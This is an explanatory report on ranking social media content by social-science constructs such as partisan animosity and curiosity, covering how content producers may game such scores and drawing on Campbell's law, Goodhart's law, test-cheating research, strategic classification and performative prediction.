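# How Content Producers Adapt to Ranking by Social-Science Constructs

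## What is construct-based ranking?

Most social media feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to view, click, watch or share each one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes critics' concern that this selects for sensational and polarising material. Construct-based ranking replaces or supplements those predictions with an estimate of some quality of the content, such as how much partisan animosity a post expresses, how constructive a comment is, or how far readers can trust a source. It can be applied to feeds, comment sections and search results.

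In social science, a construct is a quality, such as respect, that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from signs. An indicator is something measurable that counts as evidence of the construct, such as a rater's judgement of whether a comment shows courtesy toward views its author does not hold. A marker is a surface feature of a text or its source that raises or lowers an indicator. A polite phrase such as "thanks, I hadn't thought of that" might raise an indicator of respect, and a citation or an author biography might raise an indicator of trustworthiness. The construct score is the final number that a rater or a model gives the piece.

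The construct validity of that number is how well it measures the thing it is named after. Agreement between raters doesn't establish validity, since two people who both mistake politeness for respect can agree perfectly.

### From a survey to a feed

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) provide the most fully documented method in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, where they turn a measure from political science into a ranking rule. An objective function is the quantity that an algorithm is designed to raise or lower. They use "societal objective function" for one that researchers have translated from an established social-science measure.

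They began with a survey from a large experiment by Jan Voelkel and colleagues, which had tested 25 interventions on 32,059 people and used eight variables to measure antidemocratic attitudes in the United States. For the variable "support for undemocratic practices", respondents say how much they agree that their own party should, for instance, close polling stations in areas that favour its opponents or refuse to accept an election it has lost.

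Because a post has no attitudes to report, two members of the team wrote a codebook (instructions for rating texts) for judging how far a post would promote each attitude in its audience. On each variable a post gets 1 for no presence, 2 for some and 3 for strong presence, and the eight ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24. Much of the codebook follows the political-science definitions, but "emotion or exaggeration" emerged as a factor while the researchers were drafting it, so the measure also includes tone.

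The coders then rated 405 political Facebook posts from January 2023. They agreed closely on the total, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .895. This statistic is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

To apply the codebook to more posts than people could read, the team rewrote it as eight prompts for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model. They refined the wording on 205 of the posts and set aside 200 for testing. The simplest version of the resulting ranking places posts with the highest totals at the bottom of the feed. In the team's experiments, this lowered readers' partisan animosity compared with an engagement-ranked feed.

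GPT-4's totals ranked the 200 test posts in much the same order as the coders' totals did. Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, was .75, and the average error was about 1.2 points. Results for the individual variables were more mixed.

| Variable | Meaning | Alpha, coder with coder | Alpha, GPT-4 with coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | .889 | .806 |
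| Support for undemocratic practices | Giving up democratic principles for partisan gain | .798 | −.093 |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violence against the other side | .697 | .730 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Overlooking undemocratic conduct to elect one's own side | .798 | .321 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to working across parties | .810 | .689 |
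| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | .775 | .608 |
| Social distance | Avoiding personal contact with the other side | .807 | .685 |
| Biased evaluation of politicised facts | Doubting facts that suit the other side | .756 | .507 |
| Total | Sum of the eight | .895 | .778 |

GPT-4 and the coders agreed slightly less than chance would predict on undemocratic practices, the variable closest to what most people would call a threat to democracy. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of such posts. The coders gave 99 percent of the test posts a 1 on this variable and on undemocratic candidates, which leaves little to calibrate a model on and makes alpha unstable. They add, correctly, that a variable whose score rarely changes has little influence on the total.

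Rarity is only part of the explanation, though. GPT-4 matched the coders on 72.5 percent of the 200 posts, while a program that always returned 1 would have matched them on 99 percent. GPT-4 therefore rated at least 53 posts higher than the coders did.

### Inside one prompt

The published prompt for undemocratic practices suggests where those extra points came from. It lists three factors: support for undemocratic practices, such as attacking the independence of the judiciary or undermining the press (A); partisan name-calling (B1); and emotion or exaggeration (B2). A post with none of the three gets a 1, a post with B1 or B2 but not A gets a 2, and a post with all three gets a 3.

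Three invented posts illustrate the ratings. "Those crooks in the other party have WRECKED our schools!" mentions no election, court or newspaper, but it gets a 2 for support for undemocratic practices because it contains name-calling and emotion. "Ignore the other party's crooked judges, governor, before they DESTROY us!" has all three factors and gets a 3. "The governor should ignore the court's ruling on the district map" endorses an undemocratic practice (factor A) without name-calling or emotion. No rating fits it, because a 1 requires that no factor be present, a 2 requires that A be absent, and a 3 requires all three factors.

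The rule uses three factors, each present or absent, which makes eight combinations. It gives no rating for three of them: endorsements that are neither insulting nor emotional, only insulting, or only emotional. GPT-4 still has to return a number in these cases, and that number may differ between runs because the researchers used a setting that lets its answers vary.

The prompt for undemocratic candidates uses a different rule. It gives a 2 to an endorsement without insult or emotion and has no rating for name-calling without an endorsement. GPT-4 matched the coders on 97.5 percent of posts for that variable, although high scores were just as rare. The wording of the rule is therefore a plausible explanation for the weaker agreement on undemocratic practices, but the prompt for partisan violence has the same structure as the one for practices, and the model and the coders agreed well on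 violence. Perhaps the coders applied the clause about insults more readily to one variable than to the other.

The same few markers also count more than once. "Emotion or exaggeration" appears in all eight prompts and name-calling in six. Under a literal reading of the prompts, the post about the wrecked schools scores 3 on each of partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship and social distrust, and 2 on each of undemocratic practices and partisan violence, for a total of 13. The calm advice to ignore a court scores 1 on four of those five variables. Even if the model fills the gap on undemocratic practices with a 3, the post totals only 7, and a feed that demotes posts with high totals will treat it as the more democratic of the two, unless the other three variables make up the difference.

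The score can still be useful, because insult and hostility go together in ordinary political posts, and partisan animosity is a large part of what it is meant to measure. But the coders used the same scheme as the model, so a rho of .75 shows that GPT-4 can reproduce the scheme, including its treatment of tone. It is much weaker evidence that the scheme captures how far a post would turn its readers against democratic rules.

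### Four factors out of eight

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) applied the measure to live feeds on X. They call the eight factors AAPA, for antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of posts before it reached the screen. A small classifier picked out the political posts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a faster and cheaper model than GPT-4, answered a yes-or-no question about each post for each factor. A post's score is the number of yes answers, from 0 to 8, and a post counts as AAPA if it scores at least 4. About a third of the political posts that participants saw before the intervention met that threshold.

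The new prompts drop the separate lines about name-calling and emotion. Each has a definition of the attitude and a question about whether the message expresses it. A calm call to ignore a court, which the older rule missed, can now count as expressing the attitude.

The threshold also excludes a post that supports undemocratic practices, partisan violence and an undemocratic candidate but shows none of the other five factors, because it scores only 3. Such a post may be rare, since people who write this way usually sound hostile too. When Piccardi and colleagues looked at which factors tend to occur together, those three formed one group. Partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts formed another, and opposition to bipartisanship stood alone. A post that shows all four factors in the hostile group and no others scores 4, exactly at the threshold.

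For a post on that line, a single factor determines whether it is moved down. In the reduced-exposure version of the experiment, the researchers moved each AAPA post down by its position times its score times ten. A post in third place with four factors drops 3 × 4 × 10 = 120 places. The median participant viewed 94 posts a day, too few to reach it. Suppose its author now quotes the other side's figures fairly and changes nothing else, and the model no longer detects biased evaluation. The score falls to 3, the post is no longer AAPA, and it stays in third place. A third-place post with all eight factors gains much less from losing one, because it still drops 210 places instead of 240. Under the older 8-to-24 total, each point removed could raise a post slightly.

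The field study relied on the earlier validation for evidence of accuracy. That validation used Facebook posts, a three-point scale, and prompts that spelled out the factors. Jia and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 on their own prompts and got nearly the same overall rho, .76. This gives some reassurance about the change of model, but none about the yes-or-no questions or the cutoff at four.

### Bridging attributes

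Negative constructs like animosity push content down, but Google's Jigsaw unit built scores meant to raise it. Websites send comments to Jigsaw's Perspective API and get back scores. The API first detected toxic language, and Jigsaw later added experimental "bridging attributes", qualities it associates with constructive talk across social divides. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025), which tested these attributes for ranking comments, lists seven: nuance, compassion, personal story, reasoning, curiosity, affinity and respect.

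Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), some of them at Jigsaw, define several of these constructs in *Annotator in the Loop*. Curiosity means trying to clarify something or asking follow-up questions to understand a person or topic better. Compassion means identifying with other people's feelings or showing concern for them. Reasoning means making specific or well-argued points without disrespect or provocation.

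Jigsaw had people label comments from online forums, then fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model on the labels. The AAPA score, by contrast, uses written factors that a model checks. Jigsaw's model has no explicit rule that awards points for a question mark or a personal anecdote. Any feature of wording that correlated with the raters' labels can affect the score, and a producer would have to find those features by trial and error.

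One published part of the training data is a set of 11,973 comments from news sites. Seven US-based raters labelled them after group training and met weekly to discuss hard cases. Their agreement (alpha) was .625 for curiosity, .489 for respect, .442 for compassion and .435 for reasoning. That is well above the agreement among isolated crowd workers on comparable data (.193 for curiosity, for example), but well below the coders' agreement on the AAPA total. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues caution that agreement between raters does not show whether a concept is valid. Their raters argued about the boundaries of the concepts, and "compassion" could mean taking someone's perspective or sharing a feeling. The name "reasoning" is not settled either, since Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), also at Jigsaw, use almost the same definition for "constructiveness".

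In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, researchers split 460 news readers into four groups and showed them comments on two New York Times articles, one on politics and one on restaurants. Three groups saw the comments that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories, and the fourth saw comments in the order the newspaper's site displayed them. For the political article, readers found the constructive and curious selections more informative and trustworthy than the newspaper's own. But one participant thought the top curiosity comments looked like rhetorical questions, and others found the constructive ones tiringly long. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* likewise found that its Perspective-based ranking chose much longer and more substantial comments than engagement-based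 ranking did. Careful arguments may need more words, or length may raise the score by itself, and we can't tell which from comments that nobody wrote for the score.

Stray and colleagues used the bridging attributes in a far larger trial, on the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people. One of their algorithms sorted posts and comments by the average of the positive attributes. Another subtracted scores for toxicity, moral outrage and similar qualities. Both algorithms moved items by about 30 percent of the length of the batch.

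The word "score" applies only loosely to two other algorithms in the same trial. One asked a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Democrat and the average Republican would each find a post, and counted the post as bridging if both ratings were at least 3. The team did not systematically validate these ratings. The other algorithm added posts from 95 news outlets that the rating organisations NewsGuard and Ad Fontes both list as highly reliable. It judged the source and ignored the quality of the individual article.

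According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run only until December 31, 2026, partly because advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool. A platform can now get a curiosity score by prompting a general language model, much as Jia's team did for antidemocratic attitudes.

### Who stands to gain from a better score

In this report, a producer is anyone who makes content and gains from its reach. Publishers, such as news sites and health portals, depend on advertising and subscriptions, so they lose income when their ranking falls. Most also have a reputation to protect, which limits how far they will go to prevent this. Creators post under their own identity and want a following that they can turn into sponsorship for an influencer, sales for a marketer or votes for a politician. Influence operations are organised attempts to shift opinion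 while hiding who is behind them. Their operators want a message to spread and be believed, and they can usually abandon an account once it stops working.

Any content producer can respond to a construct score by changing the quality it is supposed to measure. A politician who stops insulting opponents because insults now reduce reach, and argues with them instead, has made an improvement, whatever the motive. Gaming means raising the score without improving the quality, as when the politician deletes the insult but leaves in the call to ignore the courts. Improvement and gaming can produce the same score, and sometimes nearly the same text.

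The researchers who built these measures know that producers may react. Jia and colleagues warn that bad actors could exploit their method to manipulate rankings. Stray and colleagues expect that major creators, including journalists and politicians, may change their behaviour if widely used algorithms favour constructive content. They note that their own design could not estimate such effects. It re-ranked individual readers' feeds and barely changed the rewards for the people who wrote the posts.

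That is also true of the validation samples. The Facebook posts date from January 2023, before the AAPA prompts existed, and people wrote them for their followers and for Facebook's own algorithm. The news-site comments used for the bridging attributes date from 2015 to 2017, years before Jigsaw offered a score for curiosity or compassion. Every accuracy or agreement figure given here therefore describes texts by people who did not know their writing would be measured this way and could gain no reach by scoring well.

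## Why does a measure get worse once it decides who is seen?

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; reprinted in *Evaluation and Program Planning*, 1979). People distrusted the vote counts despite elaborate precautions, but trusted the census, which had few. Campbell thought they were right about both. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had always tried to corrupt the counts, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. The posts that researchers used to validate construct scores are like the census, because those scores were not yet being used to decide who was seen.

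Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...".

Campbell used examples from policing to show that pressure on a measure can corrupt both the measure and the work it monitors. Where officials judged a department by its clearance rate, the share of crimes it solved, officers could raise the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case. This distorts the rate but may leave the policing much as it was. Campbell also cited Jerome Skolnick, who found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. In those cases, the pressure had corrupted the handling of criminal cases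 as well as the clearance rate.

A measure can also stay accurate while the activity it measures gets worse. Soviet factories with production targets set by weight made their heaviest items, such as the largest nails, while factories with targets set by quantity made their smallest. In Vietnam, the US military tried to replace inflated estimates of enemy casualties with a figure it could verify, the number of bodies left on the battlefield. It then judged units by that number, and Campbell argued that the pressure to raise it contributed to the My Lai massacre.

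In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test. They argued in their defense that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. A producer who fills comments with empty questions could say the same about a platform that rewards curiosity scores.

Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, and he chose cases where measures had failed. His cases show how the corruption happens, but not how often.

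### Two hundred posts

Suppose a feed contains 100 careful posts and 100 careless ones. Of these, 80 careful posts and 20 careless ones carry a marker, such as a link to a source. Then 80 percent of the marked posts are careful, so a platform that promotes marked posts will mostly promote careful ones.

Once authors learn that the marker increases reach, 90 posts of each kind carry it. Half of the marked posts are now careful, the same share as among all posts. Nobody has become more or less careful, but the number of marked posts has risen from 100 to 180, so a platform that looked only at its scores might conclude that its users had become more careful.

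The marker loses its value because the careless authors come to use it as often as the careful ones. If only 40 of them had added it, 69 percent of marked posts (90 out of 130) would still be careful. How many add it depends on how hard it is to add and what they gain from it. Formal models of producers' responses can specify this relationship.

So far only the indicator has changed. Now suppose 20 careful authors spend their fact-checking time finding links instead, and their posts become careless. Or suppose looking for links leads 40 careless authors to read the sources and correct their mistakes. In both cases, 90 percent of each group has the marker.

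| Situation | Careful posts out of 200 | Careful posts among marked posts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the marker affects ranking | 100 | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Authors add the marker and change nothing else | 100 | 90 of 180 (50%) |
| Some careful authors stop checking | 80 | 72 of 180 (40%) |
| Some careless authors start checking | 140 | 126 of 180 (70%) |

Rewarding a marker can do some good even if the marker stops working as a measure. In the last case, the marker is just as useless for telling posts apart, because 70 percent of marked posts are careful, the same share as among all posts. But someone who reads the whole feed sees a larger share of careful posts than at the start, while someone who reads only marked posts sees a slightly smaller share, down from 80 percent.

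### Goodhart's law and its variants

The British economist Charles Goodhart made a related remark in 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference on monetary economics. Some statistical relationships that central banks relied on had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures of money that the banks had targeted. Goodhart said that any observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", appears in a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities, according to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*.

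Goodhart's law is about a statistical relationship, which can fail without anyone cheating, while Campbell's law covers how people respond to pressure and the damage this does to their work.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can stop tracking a goal. In the regressional variant, the score equals quality plus random error, so many of the highest-scoring posts have large positive errors. In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds for ordinary texts fails for unusual ones. For example, one question may show curiosity, but fifteen in a row probably don't. Neither variant requires producers to adapt. One news reader took some comments with high curiosity scores for rhetorical questions, but the people who wrote them had never heard of the score.

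In the causal variant, whoever uses the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. A platform would do this if it automatically attached a source link to every post. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with text. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a model trained to score answers may learn to reward length. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

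Only the adversarial variant involves other people with their own goals, so it is the one that applies when producers adapt. Producers can still make use of the other three variants, for instance by padding a comment to exploit the link between length and quality. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish producers who already have a conflicting goal from those who acquire one because of the reward. An influence operation that words its propaganda politely is an example of the first kind, which they consider closest to Campbell's law. A health site that invents author biographies because biographies now bring traffic is an example of the second. They call this second kind a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

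They also give a small model of the first situation. The platform's score is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the quality it wants and X is anything else that raises the score. The producer chooses posts by M_A = G_A × X, where G_A is how well a post serves the producer's own aim. Suppose an influence operation drafts many messages and publishes only those that are both good propaganda and very polite. When the platform promotes high scores, it promotes politeness. Among these messages the polite ones are also the effective propaganda, so the platform spreads propaganda even though it never scored posts for it.

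### What the score leaves out and what it lets in

Test developers faced similar problems long before platforms did. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two threats to construct validity present in every assessment.

A measure that is too narrow leaves out important parts of the construct, a flaw Messick called construct underrepresentation. Producers can neglect those parts without lowering their scores. If a trustworthiness score counts citations but doesn't check whether they support the text, a publisher can replace a fact-checker with someone who adds links.

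A measure can also respond to things that aren't part of the construct. Messick called this construct-irrelevant variance, and one form of it, construct-irrelevant easiness, gives people scores that are too high. His examples include a musician whose sight-reading test uses a piece the musician has practised. Similarly, a comment might gain points for reasoning just by being long. Irrelevant features can also make scores too low. A wordy science test gives low scores to students who know the science but read poorly, and a reasoning measure may give low scores to careful people writing in a second language.

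These threats, which can both affect the same score, roughly match the two halves of Campbell's law. Irrelevant variance lets producers inflate the score, and underrepresentation lets them neglect the parts of their work that the score doesn't measure.

It isn't always clear what is irrelevant to a construct. Messick noted that skill in communicating mathematical ideas could count as irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but that American teachers' standards include it in the broader construct of "mathematical power". Similarly, if respect means an attitude towards other people, a polite phrase is only a sign of it, but if respect means treating people politely, the phrase is part of it. A platform has to decide which definition it is using before it can say that a politician who has become more polite is gaming the measure.

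Messick also argued that validity is a property of what a score means, which depends partly on who is responding and in what context. A prompt that works on Facebook posts from January 2023 may therefore fail on posts by people who have read the prompt. Similarly, *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) argues that traditional ways of validating tests are inadequate once the stakes are high, because they don't separate meaningful gains from inflated ones.

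### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

In *Rotten Apples*, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) measured one kind of score inflation directly. They used Chicago pupils' answers to every question on a standardised test between 1993 and 2000 to look for classrooms where teachers or administrators had cheated, for example by changing answer sheets.

They combined two kinds of evidence. The first was an unusually large rise in a class's scores followed by an unusually small rise, or a fall, the next year. They ranked each class's gains from 0 to 1 against other classes, then added the square of this year's rank to the square of one minus next year's rank. A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next gets 0.95² + 0.90² = 1.71. A good teacher's class that goes from the 95th to the 60th gets only 1.06.

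The other evidence was suspicious answers, such as many pupils giving identical answers to a run of questions, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In honest classrooms, suspicious answers and large swings in scores should be largely unrelated, and in most of the data they were. But among the classes with the most suspicious answers, large swings became sharply more common. Jacob and Levitt treated the excess over the trend in the other classes as cheating.

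They estimated that cheating occurred in between 3.4 and 5.6 percent of classrooms on at least one of four tests each year, depending on the cutoffs. They summarise this as a minimum of 4 to 5 percent, because the method misses a lot of cheating. When they simulated a teacher correcting three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, the method detected it only 4 percent of the time.

In 2002 the school system let researchers retest more than 100 classrooms under conditions that prevented cheating. The classes they most suspected had originally shown a reading gain of 28.8 points since the previous year, about twice the city average, but the retest showed a gain of only 12.6. Classes with large gains and no suspicious answers had gained 20.6 points on the original test and 21.1 on the retest. This is strong evidence that the method could separate inflated gains from real ones.

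Cheating also depended on the stakes. From 1996, schools where too few pupils reached national reading norms were put on probation, and pupils in some grades had to pass the test to move up. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in average or better ones, where these rules threatened few people.

The 4 to 5 percent figure can't be applied to feeds. Changing answer sheets is serious misconduct, while adding a citation or a courteous phrase is usually legal and easy to defend, so more producers may be willing to do it. Even a low rate of gaming can matter when a feed shows only the highest-scoring posts. If a feed shows the top 100 of 1,000 posts, and 50 gamed posts all reach the top 100, they make up half of what readers see.

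### When incentivised measures stay useful

Plenty of measures work reasonably well when rewards are attached to them. England's National Health Service set a target that no emergency patient should wait more than four hours. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied all 155 hospital trusts and found dramatic improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of the predicted harmful side effects. Later figures from VoxEU, an economics site, show a spike in waits of just under four hours, so hospitals were clearly working to the threshold. We can't tell from the spike alone whether they were treating people sooner or rushing decisions.

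According to *Campbell's Law*, an article on the philosophy of education, everyone accepts that such corruption sometimes happens, but people disagree about whether it happens most of the time. The Fordham Institute, an American education policy organisation, points out that Campbell himself considered measurement essential and believed people could reduce the distortion.

A close match between the measure and the goal helps. Patients want shorter waits, so an honestly recorded fall in waiting time is already an improvement, whereas nobody wants a higher curiosity score for its own sake. But a close match isn't enough. In *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*, Koretz (2005) warns against relying only on aligning tests with what schools should teach. He also recommends attainable targets, several measures and a role for professional judgement.

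A measure also holds up better when a high score is harder to fake than to earn. In Chicago, cheating was 65 percent less likely in mixed-grade classrooms, where pupils took different tests at the same time and altering answers was therefore harder. Producers face no similar obstacle to adding a polite phrase to a post.

Measures stay more accurate when less depends on them, especially near a cutoff. Jacob and Levitt warn that strict thresholds combined with strong incentives invite distortion. Producers have less reason to adapt to a small adjustment to a feed than to a rule that hides a post. The stakes for publishers can also rise suddenly when a platform changes its ranking, as Facebook did in 2018.

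How strictly a platform selects matters even if nobody games the score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models a score as quality plus error and calculates what happens as the cutoff rises. If both are normally distributed and quality varies more than error, raising the cutoff keeps raising the average quality of the selected items. For example, if quality has four times the variance of the error and the two are independent, items above a very high cutoff m have an average quality of about 0.8m. However, the score becomes less and less useful for ranking those top items against each other.

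Heavy-tailed errors, where a few are enormous, can reverse the result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, then among the top items, higher scores go with lower quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi work through a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to accompany low quality, and average quality falls towards its minimum as the cutoff rises. They don't model adversaries, but a producer who keeps trying new wordings until one scores higher than it deserves is searching for large errors, and producers with poor content have the most to gain from finding them.

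Finally, the measure needs a check that the people it rewards can't prepare for. An outside evaluator exposed the Texarkana contractors, and the retest exposed the Chicago classrooms. For a post about a school budget, the check might involve someone comparing the post with the budget.

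## How can producers' responses be modelled?

Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning, offers one way to work out how many careless authors will add a source link. It studies classifiers whose subjects can change their features, by spending effort or money, to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the Contestant reads it and decides what to change before the Jury applies it. In construct-based ranking, the Jury is the platform and the Contestant is a producer.

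In their opening example, a school knows that children from homes with many books do better. If it counts books when choosing pupils, parents can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues assume that a producer with features x moves to the features y that maximise f(y) − c(x, y), where f(y) is what the producer gains from the platform's decision about y and c(x, y) is the cost of getting from x to y. The platform wants its decisions to be right after everyone has moved. The right decision is defined by a producer's original features, so moving never makes a producer more deserving, and every response in the model is gaming.

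### Raising the bar

Suppose a platform promotes articles that have at least 20 links to sources. Promotion is worth 10 to a producer and each link costs 2, so anyone within 5 links of the bar will add them. (A producer exactly 5 short breaks even. Assume it adds the links anyway.)

Ten careful producers would naturally use 20, 21 and so on up to 29 links, and ten careless ones would use 10 to 19. If nobody reacts to the rule, a threshold of 20 links separates the two groups perfectly. If producers do react, the careless ones with 15 to 19 links add enough to pass. The platform can exclude them by raising the threshold to 25, because even the careless producer with 19 links would then need six more, at a cost of 12. But the careful producers with 20 to 24 links would also fall short, and would have to add links to get a promotion they previously got without changing anything.

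| Bar | Careful producers promoted | Careless producers promoted | Total cost to careful producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, nobody reacts | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20, producers react | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 22, producers react | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 25, producers react | 10 | 0 | 30 |

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost to a deserving person of being accepted. With the bar at 25, the burden is 3. The paper proves that any rule that is more accurate, after people adapt, than the rule the platform would use if nobody gamed it also imposes a larger social burden. The proof assumes that the cost of looking more deserving rises with the size of the change, and that looking less deserving has no cost. A platform that cares about both accuracy and burden might set the bar at 22.

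Careful producers bear a greater burden when markers take less effort to add. If a link takes 1 unit of effort instead of 2, careless producers can raise their scores by 10, so the platform has to raise the threshold to 30 to keep them out. The ten careful producers then spend 55 units of effort in total. If links take no effort, no threshold can keep careless producers out.

Producers also face different costs. Imagine ten small publishers that are just as careful and have the same 20 to 29 links, but have no research staff and pay 4 for each extra link. With the bar at 25 links, their social burden is 6, twice that of the other careful producers. The three with 20, 21 and 22 links drop out, because the extra links would cost them more than promotion is worth. Milli and colleagues prove that when one group's costs are a fixed multiple of another's, raising the bar never narrows the gap in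 burden between the groups.

Under fairly general conditions, the gap also widens when adapting is equally hard for both groups but the deserving members of one group start out looking less deserving. For example, careful job applicants writing in a second language may look careless because of their grammatical mistakes. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans likewise tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did.

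A high bar can also turn away producers who have improved. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models a game in which bad users can either fake or improve. An institution with a medium bar accepts both fakers and improvers, while one with a high bar rejects both, along with good users who do nothing extra. Raising the bar from medium to high therefore removes the reward for improving as well as for faking.

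The trade-off that Milli and colleagues found applies when a platform moves a single threshold and the effort producers need to adapt stays the same, but it does not necessarily hold across different classifiers. In experiments reported in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), the social burden tended to be highest for models of middling accuracy and was consistently lower for the most accurate ones. The trend was noisy, and models with similar accuracy could lead to very different burdens. A platform may therefore be able to avoid some of the burden by choosing better things to measure.

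### Retraining on the response

Hardt and colleagues' Jury anticipates how people will react. In practice, platforms often retrain their models on recent data, which already reflect people's reactions to the last model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of this cycle. Its central concept is the distribution map, which takes a model's settings θ, such as a cutoff score, to D(θ), the distribution of data that appears once people respond to that model. Strategic classification is a special case, in which D(θ) comes from drawing producers at random and letting each make its best response to θ.

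If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error, or loss, on an item z, the performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if its settings have the lowest performative risk when each alternative is judged on the data it would itself produce. It is performatively stable if no other settings would do better on the data it has already produced, so retraining it on that data leaves it unchanged.

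Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal predictions can differ. The same can happen with readers' trust. Suppose 60 percent of readers trust a certain kind of article when the platform predicts 50 percent, and each extra point in the prediction raises the real share by a quarter of a point, perhaps because the platform displays the article more prominently. The stable prediction is 63.3 percent, which matches the share of readers who then trust the article. The optimal prediction is 70 percent, although only 65 percent then trust it. The higher prediction makes readers' reactions more uniform and so easier to predict, which lowers the average squared error slightly, from 0.232 to 0.230. Both predictions would be the same whether or not the article deserved trust.

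Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the model's settings change by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. The movement of the distribution is measured by the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss must rise as the settings move away from the best ones. Smoothness, β, is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if that number is below 1. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining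 may not converge.

Suppose the platform sets its bar at the average number of links in recent articles. This minimises the squared loss ½(z − θ)². For this loss, γ and β both equal 1, so the condition is ε < 1. Suppose also that the average is 10 plus ε times the last bar.

| Sensitivity | Successive bars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| ε = 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | Never settles |

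With ε = 0.5, each round halves the distance to 20, where 10 + 0.5 × 20 gives 20 again. With ε = 1.2, each increase in the bar leads to a larger increase in the next round.

This calculation does not include quality. At the stable bar the average article has 20 links, twice as many as when the bar was zero, but its producer may have checked the facts no better than before. If careful and careless producers each added 10 links, the bar would still stop moving and the model would still predict link counts correctly, so convergence is not evidence that producers have improved.

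### Can retraining find quality?

Hardt (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He divides the outcome a platform predicts into a part that doesn't depend on the model and a part that reflects the model's last prediction. If a platform predicts how long people will watch a video, the first part might be the video's quality, and the second arises because the platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently.

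He then adds regularisation, a penalty on large predictions. In the bar example with ε = 1.2, this means dividing each new average by 1 + δ, where δ is the size of the penalty. With δ = 1.4, the bars rise from 0 to 4.2, 6.3 and 7.3, eventually settling at 8.3. Any δ above 0.2 would stop the runaway increase, though the bar would no longer equal the average number of links. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that extra regularisation can remove the equilibria that matter. Hardt shows that when the echo is equally strong for every item, it only rescales the predictions. Retraining then settles on a multiple of the independent part, so if that part is quality, the platform ends up ranking by quality.

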